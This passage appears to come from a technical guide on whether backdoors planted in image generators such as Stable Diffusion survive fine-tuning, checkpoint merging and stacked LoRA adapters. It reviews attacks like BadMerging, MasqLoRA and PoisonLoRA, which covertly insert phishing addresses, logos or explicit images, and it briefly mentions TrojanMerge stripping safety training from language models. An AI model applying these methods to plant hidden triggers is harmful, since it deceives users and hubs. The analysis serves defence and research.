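Training the denoiser doesn't affect either side of this formula. After fine-tuning, if a prompt for boats on a lake includes the trigger, it still reaches the denoiser as a prompt for Rick Astley, and the denoiser probably draws him in watercolour. The backdoor would stop working only if training left the denoiser unable to draw Rick Astley, the backdoor's target, at all.

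The invisible backdoor by Zhang and colleagues is also in the text encoder. They used information from the denoiser while planting it but changed only the encoder, so training only the denoiser would not change the encoder's weights.

Some training programs update the text encoder, and some LoRA adapters include changes to it. A user therefore has to know which parts of the model her program trains.

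| What the user trains | Backdoor in the text encoder | Backdoor in the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser only | Encoder weights identical | May weaken |
| Text encoder only | May weaken | Denoiser weights identical, but they receive different inputs |
| Both | May weaken | May weaken |
| One new word, by textual inversion | Existing weights identical | Existing weights identical |

Hydra changes both components. If a user trains only the denoiser, the part of the backdoor in the encoder remains exactly as it was.

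An encoder that fine-tuning leaves untouched keeps the same weights, so a user can hash each of its blocks and compare the hashes with those of a trusted copy of the original at the same numerical precision. If they all match, the encoder has not been altered, even if the rest of the model has been fine-tuned for years. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three encoders to check.

### Watermarks built to survive

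Some companies train a watermark, a hidden sign, into their models and want it to survive fine-tuning, so that they can check whether a competitor's model is a retrained copy. Watermarks therefore provide separate evidence about how long planted behaviour lasts under fine-tuning.

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from a different group than EvilEdit, is a watermark that works like a harmless backdoor. When the owner puts a secret trigger at the start of a prompt, the model hides a message of several bits in the image. A separate program can read the message, but people see a normal image.

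They compared three watermarks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by training each model with LoRA on pictures from the Naruto cartoons:

- WatermarkDM, which produces one fixed picture in response to a trigger prompt, failed after about 800 steps. The picture was no longer recognisable.
- AquaLoRA, which hides a message in every image without needing a trigger, failed in fewer than 100 steps.
- SleeperMark's program still read nearly every bit correctly after 1,600 steps. Guessing would get half of them right.

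WatermarkDM is the clearest case here of ordinary fine-tuning removing a triggered behaviour. The behaviour lasted for about 800 steps with LoRA, whereas BadT2I's corner patch lasted for at least 10,000. The supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) offers a hypothesis to explain this. WatermarkDM learns its picture from a single image, much as a model learns what a user's dog looks like, so new subjects and styles may compete with it. SleeperMark's trigger has the same effect whatever the prompt describes, which may separate it from what fine-tuning changes.

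It would also fit BadT2I, whose patch appeared in the same corner with many different captions. But the two tests also used different kinds of training data. BadT2I fine-tuned on the kind of pictures the model already knew, while the Naruto pictures were in a style it had to learn. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from the backdoor and how much from the training data.

Other work on watermarks suggests that fragility is common. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that watermarks withstood direct attempts to evade them but were vulnerable to attacks that fine-tuned the model. In *RoMa*, Xie, Min and colleagues (2025) say earlier watermarks have the same weakness. They make the watermark less sensitive to changes along a certain path through the space of possible weights, and report that this made it considerably more robust to fine-tuning.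 In terms of the gradient argument, they try to keep the Jacobian small in the directions that later training is likely to take.

Developers of a new watermark or attack have a reason to show that older ones do worse. SleeperMark still shows that planted behaviour can survive a realistic amount of LoRA training if someone designs it to. It is weaker evidence about a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, because SleeperMark adds a faint pattern that only a trained program can read, which may be easier to preserve than a different subject in the picture.

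### Suppressed concepts that return

Developers sometimes train an image model to stop drawing certain things, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that harmless fine-tuning can bring these things back. They applied two suppression methods, ESD and SDD, to Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned the models on pictures of Pokémon, pictures from Naruto and anime drawings from the site Danbooru, after checking that none showed nudity. The table gives the percentage of images with exposed body parts when the prompts asked for or hinted at nudity.

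| Model and training method | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The training pictures can't have taught the models to draw nudity, because the same training slightly reduced nudity in the model without suppression. Kim and colleagues looked at images from every 200 training steps and found that nudity returned before the model had learned the anime style.

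They also subtracted the weight changes made by fine-tuning from the original model, which then drew less nudity even when prompted to draw it. Some of those changes were apparently the opposite of the ones made by safety training. When they detached the safety training as a separate adapter, fine-tuned the model without it and then put it back, the ESD model's average rose only from 4.5% to 6.1%.

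These results suggest both that a backdoor could survive fine-tuning and that fine-tuning could weaken it. The suppressed ability remained in the weights, although ordinary tests of the safe model would have shown little sign of it, which supports the view that training can hide a behaviour without deleting it. But the suppression was itself added to the model late, as a backdoor is, and harmless training undid much of it.

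The trigger probably explains the difference. Safety training changes how a model responds to ordinary words about people and bodies, and many pictures used for fine-tuning show people, so clean examples can change the weights that suppress unwanted concepts. Those examples mostly can't affect a backdoor with a rare trigger. The return of suppressed concepts therefore doesn't show whether backdoors survive clean fine-tuning.

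The findings of Kim and colleagues give a reason to distrust a repair. If a publisher finds a backdoor and trains the model until the trigger no longer works, a weakened link between trigger and target may remain, and later fine-tuning might restore it. Kim and colleagues did not test this with backdoors, but a cautious user would still try the old trigger again after each round of training.

### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5

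Most of these experiments used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which have a U-Net. There is much less evidence about models with a transformer, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Kim and colleagues tested FLUX.1 [dev] by asking for pictures with artists' signatures, and only 3% of the images had one. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures, none of which contained a signature, the share rose to 25%. The developers of FLUX have not published how they trained the model to avoid unwanted content, so it is only a guess that they deliberately suppressed signatures. Either way, the test shows that a small adapter can revive something a diffusion transformer rarely draws, though it is not direct evidence about backdoor triggers.

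Hydra's developers planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 that succeeded 94.7% of the time according to human judges, compared with 98.8% on v1.5. They didn't report separately how the 3.5 backdoors fared under fine-tuning. The gradient argument applies to both transformers and U-Nets because it assumes nothing about the network's design, but it can't be used to predict how quickly a particular backdoor would fade.

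How people adapt these models may matter more than their design. FLUX.1-dev tends to collapse under heavy retraining, so its users have a strong reason to rely on LoRA. If Hydra's results carry over, LoRA is the kind of fine-tuning that disturbs a backdoor least.

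## Whether backdoors survive checkpoint merging

After fine-tuning, the watercolour hobbyist merged her checkpoint with two others from Civitai. Merging involves no training on new pictures that could correct a backdoor, but it mixes the backdoor's weight changes with those of the other models. In experiments, this has removed many ordinary backdoors. Backdoors designed to survive merging have often remained almost intact, though nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers and small image generators.

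### How much of a backdoor a merge keeps

People usually merge models that descend from the same base. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ those of the $i$-th model. The difference $\theta_i - \theta_0$ is that model's task vector, and the merge is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The user chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i$. If they add up to 1, the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the checkpoints.

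Suppose that one parent, model $j$, has a backdoor. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, a paper on removing backdoors from merged models, split such a model's task vector into two parts:

$$\theta_j - \theta_0 = \Delta_{\text{useful}} + \Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The merged model then contains $\alpha_j\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$. In an equal merge of three checkpoints, a third of the backdoor's weight change remains. A user can't separate this change from the attacker's other changes without a clean version of the attacker's model.

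Repeated merging multiplies the coefficients. If someone merges the backdoored model half-and-half with a clean one, and two more people do the same with each result, the final model keeps

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$$

of the original change.

Some merges don't dilute the backdoor at all. "Add difference" merging computes $A + m(B - C)$, where $C$ is usually the model $B$ was fine-tuned from, so with $m = 1$ it adds everything $B$ learned to $A$. Saving a LoRA adapter into a checkpoint at full strength also keeps the adapter's whole change. Task arithmetic, a method common in research, often multiplies every task vector by 0.3 however many there are, so adding more models doesn't reduce each one's contribution.

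| Operation | Share of the backdoor's weight change that remains |
|---|---|
| Equal average of two models | 50% |
| Equal average of four models | 25% |
| Three half-and-half merges in a row | 12.5% |
| Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 | 30% |
| Add difference with a multiplier of 1 | 100% |
| LoRA saved into a checkpoint at strength 1 | 100% |

These percentages assume that none of the other models has the same backdoor. If the backdoor is in the common base, every parent starts with it, and averaging identical changes leaves them intact. For example, a backdoor in Illustrious could keep its full strength in a merge of twenty checkpoints built on that model, except for whatever fine-tuning had removed. If two of four equally weighted parents descend from one backdoored checkpoint, half of the change may remain instead of a quarter. A user can work this out only if somebody has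 recorded the parents and coefficients.

A merge can also treat parts of a model differently. If the user averages the denoisers but takes the text encoder from one parent, a text-encoder backdoor survives intact if it was in that parent's encoder and disappears otherwise.

### Why the behaviour may not fade with the weights

In the two-weight toy model of fine-tuning, the attacker set the trigger's weight to 5. Suppose the target appears whenever the trigger adds more than 1 to the output. Each half-and-half merge with a clean model halves the weight, so three merges reduce it to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625. The backdoor still works every time after the first two merges, but never after the third.

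Real networks are less tidy. Zhu and colleagues build on an earlier finding about models fine-tuned from the same base. If $f$ stands for a model's features, the numbers it computes internally from an input, then averaging two models' weights roughly averages their features:

$$f(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j) \approx \alpha f(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha)f(\theta_j)$$

The approximation error is at most $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)\lambda\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ is an upper bound on how sharply the features curve between the two models. The factor $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.125 for a 50/50 merge and 0.045 for a 10/90 merge. The approximation is therefore least reliable for equal merges and for models whose weights are far apart.

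Even if the features change in proportion, the output may not. An image classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so a backdoor that used to put its target label far ahead of the others can lose half its strength and still produce that label. An image generator runs its denoiser many times and feeds each result into the next step, so later steps might amplify or correct a weakened push towards the target.

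Zhang, Guo and colleagues saw a sudden drop of this kind in a small image generator while testing DiffSafeMerge, their defence for merged diffusion models. In one merge, they reduced the suspect contributions in four equal steps. The ASR was still 100% after two steps, fell to 0.7% after the third and reached zero after the fourth.

### BadMerging and unknown coefficients

An attacker who publishes a model can't know what other people will merge it with or which coefficients they will choose. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first backdoor attack designed for this situation. The experiments used image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. In the main test, the attacker contributed one of six models, each trained for a different task. The trigger was a small patch in the picture.

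Four older attacks had success rates of 89% to 100% before merging, but none exceeded 30% afterwards with any of the five merging methods tested. BadNets, one of the simplest, fell from 100% to 5% or less. BadMerging still succeeded 96.7% to 99.98% of the time after merging.

The older attacks failed because they depended on a large coefficient. At full strength, a conventional backdoor moves the features of all triggered pictures into one tight cluster, which the classifier assigns to the target class. As the coefficient falls, the features drift back towards where the pictures' real content would put them.

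BadMerging uses a trigger that exploits a weakness already in the public base model, so the trigger has some effect even when the merging coefficient for the attacker's model is close to zero. The attacker also trains the backdoor to work at higher coefficients, up to full strength. Neither measure was enough alone. After merging, the attack succeeded 11% to 52% of the time with only the special trigger, and at most 22% of the time with only the special training.

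Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. With one merging method, a clean merged model scored 76.5% on its six tasks and a backdoored one scored 76.4%. The attacker could also target another contributor's task. An attacker who supplied a model for everyday objects could make the merged classifier label pictures of other cars as an Acura RL, with success rates of 89% to 96%.

Merging more models weakened the attack only slightly, from a 100% success rate with two tasks to 92.5% with eight. But this test used task arithmetic, which normally keeps each coefficient at 0.3, so it is weak evidence about an equal average of eight models, where each coefficient would be 0.125.

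The original attack changed all the weights of the attacker's image encoder. *LoBAM* (2024) found that existing attacks on merged models were too weak when the attacker had only enough compute for LoRA training, and introduced a way to amplify the harmful part of the weight change. When Zhu and colleagues later tested LoBAM on merged classifiers, it succeeded 86% of the time, so this kind of attack can work without full fine-tuning.

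### One backdoored model among ten

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of dilution in *Backdoor Vectors*. They subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned classifier from those of a backdoored one trained for the same task. Adding this difference, the backdoor vector, to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor.

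They then merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, giving each a coefficient of 0.1. They also made stronger backdoors by combining several versions of an attack and keeping only the weight changes that agreed in direction. The table shows the ASR in per cent after merging, for two image datasets.

| Backdoor in one of the ten models | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 0.3 |
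| BadNets, combined versions | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| BadMerging, combined versions | 97.2 | 99.99 |

All the attacks had the same merge coefficient, but their success rates ranged from near zero to near 100%. A user who knows that a suspect parent contributed only 10% of a merged model therefore still knows little about whether its backdoor works.

Some of BadMerging's success comes from a weakness in the base model rather than from the attacker's file. Pawlak and colleagues found that triggers based on this weakness kept working even when all the merged models were clean, so removing the attacker's contribution would not remove the weakness. BadNets uses a fixed pattern that doesn't exploit such a weakness, and it had no effect unless a backdoored model was in the merge.

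In these experiments, the attacker chose a patch to add to the input images. Someone attacking a text-to-image model would need words or characters that already pushed the base model towards the target. The classifier results don't show how easily an attacker could find such text.

### Attempts to remove a backdoor during merging

Pawlak and colleagues also tried subtraction as a defence. The defender plants a simple backdoor in her own copy of a model, calculates its backdoor vector and subtracts that vector from the merged model, hoping that it resembles the attacker's. On ImageNet100, this reduced BadMerging's ASR from 84% to about 65%. The defence hardly affected the strengthened version of the attack, which still succeeded more than 99.8% of the time.

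Zhu and colleagues' method was much more effective. They train an extra model to resist disturbances that resemble a backdoor's effect on the features, then merge it with the suspect model. They trained it on 10,000 ordinary pictures without needing to know the trigger. BadMerging's ASR fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, while average accuracy over six tasks fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. In the same test, subtraction left an ASR of 64.2% and cut accuracy to 42.9%. The extra model did so well partly because it could learn from labelled pictures, and a text-to-image model has no list of correct labels to train against.

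*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposed Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which finds weights that react strongly to artificial disturbances and resets them to the base model's values. DAM reduced the attack success rate by only 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

Their tests of ordinary merging are more informative. They merged two backdoored classifiers with four clean ones, using an attack not specially designed for merging. Even with the best merging method they tried, the ASR exceeded 70% on the tasks of the two backdoored models. This is much higher than the ASR of the older attacks in the BadMerging tests, perhaps because two of the six models had backdoors or because the attack was stronger. The backdoors also affected tasks whose own models were clean. Merging with clean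 models therefore can't be relied on to dilute a backdoor, even if the attacker didn't plan for merging.

### When merging cleans a model

Researchers have merged language models to remove backdoors. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) reported that averaging text classifiers reduced the attack success rate by about 75% on average, without requiring knowledge of the triggers.

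The table shows their results for BERT, a small language model, when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each attack uses a different kind of trigger. The last column shows how often a clean model gave the attacker's label by mistake.

| Attack | Before merging | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models and one clean | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
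| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column affects how to read the others. BITE scored 47.5% after the merge, but a clean model scored 41.4%, so the merge had removed most of BITE's effect. An image generator would rarely produce an attacker's particular picture by mistake, so even a success rate of a few per cent would matter more there.

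Merging a backdoored model with one clean model left half the backdoor's weight change in place, and the attacks still succeeded 35% to 66% of the time. Merging six models worked far better, even though five of them had backdoors, because each trigger was present in only one model and merging left a sixth of its weight change. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was about 93% throughout.

Cleansing therefore depends on the parents having different backdoors, and wouldn't work on six checkpoints descended from one backdoored ancestor. The attackers in this test also didn't design their backdoors to survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues argue that the "free lunch" should be reconsidered given their own results, since an attacker can make a backdoor that survives merging with nine clean models.

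### The DiffSafeMerge experiment

DiffSafeMerge, from August 2026, provides the closest evidence on image generators. Zhang, Guo and colleagues merged pairs of unconditional diffusion models, which take no prompt. One set generated small CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, and the other generated CelebA-HQ faces.

The tests covered BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion, BadMerging and UIBDiffusion, whose triggers are hard to see. Half of the cases merged a clean model with one whose trigger produced a picture of a hat. In the other half, both models had backdoors, one for the hat and one for a cat. Every merge weighted the two models equally. UIBDiffusion models were not available for faces, which left 14 cases. A triggered picture counted as a success if its mean squared error from the target was below 0.05.

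Plain averaging reduced the attack success rate to zero in 10 of the 14 cases. Three of the other four were BadMerging cases, with rates of 100%, 100% and 48%, and the fourth was a VillanDiffusion case with 0.2%, or about two pictures in 1,024. When both parents had backdoors, the cat never appeared after plain averaging, even in merges that produced the hat every time. Both backdoors had the same coefficient, which is further evidence that the coefficient doesn't determine the outcome.

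The team also tested a method that leaves both models intact and combines their outputs at each denoising step. This brought back backdoors that averaging had removed. The worst ASR was between 53.5% and 100% in all seven cases with two backdoored parents, and zero in all seven with one clean parent. Plain averaging therefore protects users partly by mixing the weights, and those who combine models in some other way may not get that protection.

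### How DiffSafeMerge scores and shrinks contributions

DiffSafeMerge needs the parent models, a trusted copy of their common base and a few clean images. It divides each parent's task vector into groups that match blocks of the denoiser, then tests the effect of removing one group.

The method compares the effect of removing a group on ordinary noisy pictures with the effect on pictures whose noise contains an added disturbance, such as a patch or texture. A group is suspicious if it matters much more under the disturbance and pushes the output in the same direction at merge ratios of 25/75, 50/50 and 75/25. The method lowers the suspicion score of groups the model needs for ordinary denoising. It also sets a minimum score for every group from a highly suspicious parent, so that a few conspicuous groups don't hide the rest.

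If $a_{i,g}$ is the final score of group $g$ in parent $i$, between 0 and 1, the group's coefficient becomes

$$c_{i,g} = \alpha_i(1-\eta a_{i,g})$$

subject to a limit on the total change. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\alpha_i = 0.5$, $a_{i,g} = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The missing 0.4 goes back to the trusted base, not to the other parent, which might also have a backdoor. The program tries five strengths and keeps the strongest one that increases the denoising error on clean pictures by no more than 2%.

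With this defence, the team found no target in any of the 14 cases over three random seeds. They generated 3,072 triggered pictures for each CIFAR-10 target, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.125%. For faces they generated 768, so the rate could be as high as 0.5%.

The next table compares the methods on the four merges in which plain averaging left some of the backdoor. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, then the FID. In a distilled merge, a new model starts from the plain average and is trained to imitate both parents.

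| Merge | Plain average | Distilled merge | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | DiffSafeMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadMerging, one clean parent | 100 / 429.4 | 99.5 / 62.0 | 0.2 / 53.7 | 0 / 247.5 | 0 / 50.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BadMerging, two backdoored parents | 100 / 434.3 | 99.0 / 61.9 | 92.2 / 54.3 | 0 / 243.9 | 0 / 59.8 |
| Faces, BadMerging, two backdoored parents | 48.0 / 141.4 | 0 / 235.1 | 14.1 / 81.0 | 0 / 453.0 | 0 / 141.7 |
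| CIFAR-10, VillanDiffusion, two backdoored parents | 0.2 / 48.9 | 0 / 46.7 | 0 / 62.0 | 0 / 256.3 | 0 / 46.9 |

Pruning removed every target but ruined the pictures. Clean fine-tuning produced good pictures and nearly eliminated one backdoor, but left another working 92.2% of the time, which agrees with the earlier evidence that clean training alone is unreliable. For faces, clean fine-tuning gave an average FID (lower is better) of about 94 over all six cases, compared with 166 for DiffSafeMerge, so a user who cared mainly about picture quality might reasonably prefer clean fine-tuning.

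### How much the result proves

The plain merge in the first row of the table had the most alarming result, an ASR of 100%, but there is reason to doubt its practical importance. Its FID was 429.4 even without the trigger, whereas a merge of two clean models scored about 50. Its ordinary pictures were probably so bad that anyone who looked at a few samples would have discarded the model. The merge in the second row has the same problem.

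The distilled merge in the first row used the same parents and had an ASR of 99.5% with an FID of 62.0, so a model with a working backdoor can still produce fairly normal pictures. But distillation requires training, and hobbyists usually just average the weights. The plain merge of face models with an ASR of 48% is more worrying, because poor picture quality would not have distinguished it from the plain merges with no surviving backdoor. Its FID was 141.4, and theirs ranged from 82 to 248.

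A score of zero needs the same care, because a trigger can fail to produce the attacker's target and still have an effect. In the CIFAR-10 tests of the hat with DiffSafeMerge, the average error from the target was 0.2406 for all four attacks and all three seeds. Normal, varied pictures would be unlikely to agree so exactly. The triggered outputs may instead have been blank or broken in the same way.

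DiffSafeMerge also had few surviving backdoors to remove. Plain averaging had already removed the backdoors in ten cases, and the team used two of the remaining four to tune the method's settings. Only the 48% case and the 0.2% case are independent evidence that it removes a surviving backdoor. In one of the ten cases where averaging had already removed the backdoor, DiffSafeMerge raised the FID from 248 to 340 without improving safety.

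Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested variations on one of the tuning cases, the CIFAR-10 merge with two BadMerging parents. The method removed the backdoor with four or eight clean calibration images, but with 16 the ASR returned to 100%. Limiting the disturbances to two kinds also restored the backdoor. The method may be fragile, since it got worse with more data. In a separate test, however, an attacker who knew the scoring formula and trained against it still failed.

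Simpler measures did at least as well on the tuning case. Shrinking every contribution by the same factor gave an ASR of zero and an FID of 51.7, better than the full method's 57.1. Using the trusted base alone gave an ASR of zero and an FID of 52.4, but discarded everything the parents had learned. The elaborate scoring may help when the parents have skills the user wants to keep, but this test doesn't show that.

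A trusted base may also be hard to find. Someone merging two direct derivatives of SDXL can check the digest of the original SDXL. If the parents come from Illustrious or a merge with unnamed parents, their nearest common base is a community model. If that base has a backdoor, moving the parents' weights closer to the base's could strengthen the backdoor.

### No test on the models people merge

A limited search found no published experiment in which someone merged a backdoored Stable Diffusion v1.5 or SDXL checkpoint with clean ones and then tested whether the trigger still worked. The search did not cover FLUX or merged LoRAs, so such tests may exist.

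The small generators differ from these models in ways that could make backdoors either more or less likely to survive merging. They have no text encoder, and their triggers are patterns in the starting noise. Stable Diffusion v1.5 is also much larger, and a user may merge its text encoder differently or not at all. In the BadMerging tests, a larger classifier reduced the ASR by about 8 to 10%, but that is weak evidence for predictions about SDXL.

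EvilEdit would be a good candidate for a first test, because it replaces matrices that carry the prompt into the denoiser. A half-and-half merge with a clean model gives

$$W_{\text{merged}}\,c_{\text{trigger}} \approx \tfrac12 W c_{\text{target}} + \tfrac12 W c_{\text{trigger}}$$

if both parents otherwise have the same matrix $W$. The denoiser receives a mixture of the attacker's prompt and the user's. It might draw the target, the requested subject or a hybrid, and the formula can't show which. An experiment would have to try several coefficients and measure both the target and the quality of ordinary pictures, since a backdoor that survives only in ruined models is a much smaller danger.

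### Backdoors that appear only after merging

In the cases so far, at least one parent model had a working backdoor that a careful test might have found. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors in merged models whose components look harmless, and calls for security checks throughout the merging process.

The threshold in the toy model shows how this could happen. If two adapters each give the trigger a weight of 0.6, neither reaches the threshold of 1. Adding both at full strength gives 1.2, and the target appears. Averaging them would keep the weight at 0.6, so this simple version works only with operations that add contributions, such as stacking LoRA adapters.

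The classifier tests contain a milder example. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also used their special trigger without planting a backdoor. It fooled one fine-tuned model only 0.45% of the time, but worked far more often after merging. Fine-tuning had apparently suppressed a weakness in the base model, and merging restored the weakness by moving the weights back towards the base.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates a related attack on language models, TrojanMerge, in which source models that are benign on their own produce a merged model that has lost its safety training. This failure is broader than a response to a secret word, and image models have no exact equivalent. But for any model, clean tests of each parent don't show that the merge is clean, so the user also has to test the merged file.

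## LoRA adapters that carry backdoors, alone and in pairs

The watercolour hobbyist added a LoRA that sharpens fine detail to her merge before uploading it. Such an adapter can carry a backdoor, just as a checkpoint can. In 2026 researchers showed that an attacker can also split a backdoor between two adapters, so that neither has much effect until somebody loads both.

### Why an adapter suits an attacker

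To spread a backdoored checkpoint, an attacker has to persuade people to replace a model they trust with a stranger's multi-gigabyte file. With an adapter, users keep the SDXL file they got from its developer, its digest still matches, and they load a small extra file on top.

An adapter can also bypass block-by-block hashing of a text encoder, because it can change the encoder in memory after loading while the file on disk still matches the original.

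Users usually know little about who makes adapters. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that large base language models tend to come from established organisations, while individual developers share most of the adapters and no institution vets them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) adds that users often deploy these adapters after no more than a quick check. Image adapters can reach very large audiences, and one oil-painting LoRA on Civitai has 1.1 million downloads.

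Adapters also have drawbacks for an attacker. A user can easily see what an adapter changes by switching it off and regenerating an image from the same starting noise, which she can't do with a checkpoint that has no known clean parent. An adapter's low rank also limits what it can learn, and the simplest attempts to put a backdoor in one failed for this reason.

### Why simple poisoning failed on the car adapter

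The adapter that draws a car for "a car" and a cat for "a cool car" is an example of the MasqLoRA attack. Lyu and colleagues, who developed it, first tried training an ordinary LoRA on a mixture of normal car pictures and cat pictures captioned with the trigger. The resulting backdoor worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

They blame what they call semantic conflict. The text encoder's outputs for "car" and "cool car" are very similar, so training pushes the adapter to respond in opposite ways to nearly the same input. A low-rank change works well for broad, smooth adjustments, such as making every car look like a Lamborghini, but poorly for one small exception.

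MasqLoRA avoids the conflict by changing the text encoder too, as Rickrolling the Artist does. It moves the encoder's output for the trigger away from "car" and towards "cat", which the denoiser can already draw. With this change the success rate rose to 99.8% on v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

These rates are averages over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 triggered images for each. Every triggered image came from the same sentence, "a photo of a cool car", so the rates are very precise for that sentence but much less informative about the longer prompts that people write. Lyu and colleagues also made style adapters that produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures when triggered. These worked between 75% and 88% of the time across six styles and six kinds of content.

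Simple poisoning failed in the car test because the trigger was very close to an ordinary phrase. An attacker can choose a more distinctive trigger, so that failure offers little protection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that poisoned training data alone was enough to put reliable backdoors in adapters for language models.

### What happens when users stack adapters

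People often load several LoRAs at once, perhaps one for a character, one for a style and one for lighting. Lyu and colleagues tested up to four adapters together on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, followed by the CLIP score for ordinary pictures (higher is better).

| Adapters loaded | Object backdoors | Style backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 / 31.2 | 81.4 / 30.6 |
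| 2 | 96.8 / 31.1 | 77.2 / 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5 / 30.8 | 68.7 / 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6 / 27.3 | 65.5 / 23.4 |

The object backdoors barely weakened. The style backdoors weakened more, but the ordinary pictures also got worse, so a user would probably have removed some of the adapters anyway.

However, all the adapters in this test were MasqLoRAs. The test shows that several backdoored adapters can work side by side, but few users will ever encounter that combination. It did not cover the far more common case of one backdoored adapter among several harmless ones.

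Unlike averaging checkpoints, stacking adapters at full strength doesn't dilute any of them, so a backdoor can weaken only if the other adapters interfere with it.

### Poisoned copies of popular adapters

In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues tested a poisoned adapter alongside harmless ones. They poisoned seven popular LoRAs from Civitai, and the poisoned versions still worked as advertised. They call the attack PoisonLoRA and tried two forms of it.

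In one form of backdoor, an ordinary word in the prompt adds something the user did not ask for, such as a Nike logo for "sportswear" or the address of a phishing site for another common word. The victim is the person typing the prompt. In the other form, a secret key unlocks sexual or bloody pictures in an adapter that otherwise behaves normally. The person typing the key knows what it does, and the victim is the hub, because it distributes a tool that its rules forbid.

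The attack's developers wanted the backdoor to survive whatever users did with the adapter, so during training they looked for weights that kept working when the surrounding weights shifted slightly, as happens when a user changes the base model or the adapter's strength.

The researchers poisoned five LoRAs for each of the four purposes and generated 500 images per setting on DreamShaper, a popular derivative of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

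| Purpose | Success rate across five LoRAs |
|---|---|
| Phishing address | 86.4–97.8% |
| Brand logo | 91.2–96.4% |
| Sexual images, with the key | 84.8–99.2% |
| Bloody images, with the key | 90–100% |

With neutral prompts, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 4% of images. Simple poisoning failed again, producing sexual images only about 1% of the time and no phishing addresses or bloody images.

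With no adapter, DreamShaper drew a Nike logo for 13.8% of "sportswear" prompts, so that is the baseline for the logo results. A rise to over 90% is far too large to be chance. But because DreamShaper sometimes draws the logo anyway, the sabotage would be easier to deny, as with the model that draws only Pepsi.

Chen and colleagues' counting method may have slightly raised the success rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the pictures first. People then carefully checked the pictures it had rejected but only skimmed those it had accepted, so corrections were more likely to add successes than remove them. The effect is probably small, because the automatic judges wrongly accepted at most 2% of pictures in a check against human labels.

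Such an adapter is quick to make. Adding a secret key to an existing LoRA took 17 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes to train an ordinary LoRA on the same system. The logo and phishing versions took 17 to 25 minutes.

### One bad adapter among good ones

In the most useful of these tests, Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned oil-painting LoRA with a harmless one for anime characters. They varied the weight of the harmless adapter and measured how often the phishing address appeared.

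| Poisoned : harmless | Trigger alone | Trigger and the oil-painting style word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% |

A harmless adapter can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably, but only if it outweighs the poisoned one. The backdoor also recovered when the prompt included the word that activates the oil-painting style, probably because the poisoned training captions contained that word. This puts users at risk because they loaded the adapter for its style and will normally type the word.

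The adapter's strength also matters a great deal. For a line-art LoRA, three of the four backdoors hardly worked at half strength but reached roughly 90% at full strength. Turning adapters down isn't a dependable defence, though, because strength only multiplies the weights, and one file's weights can be much larger than another's.

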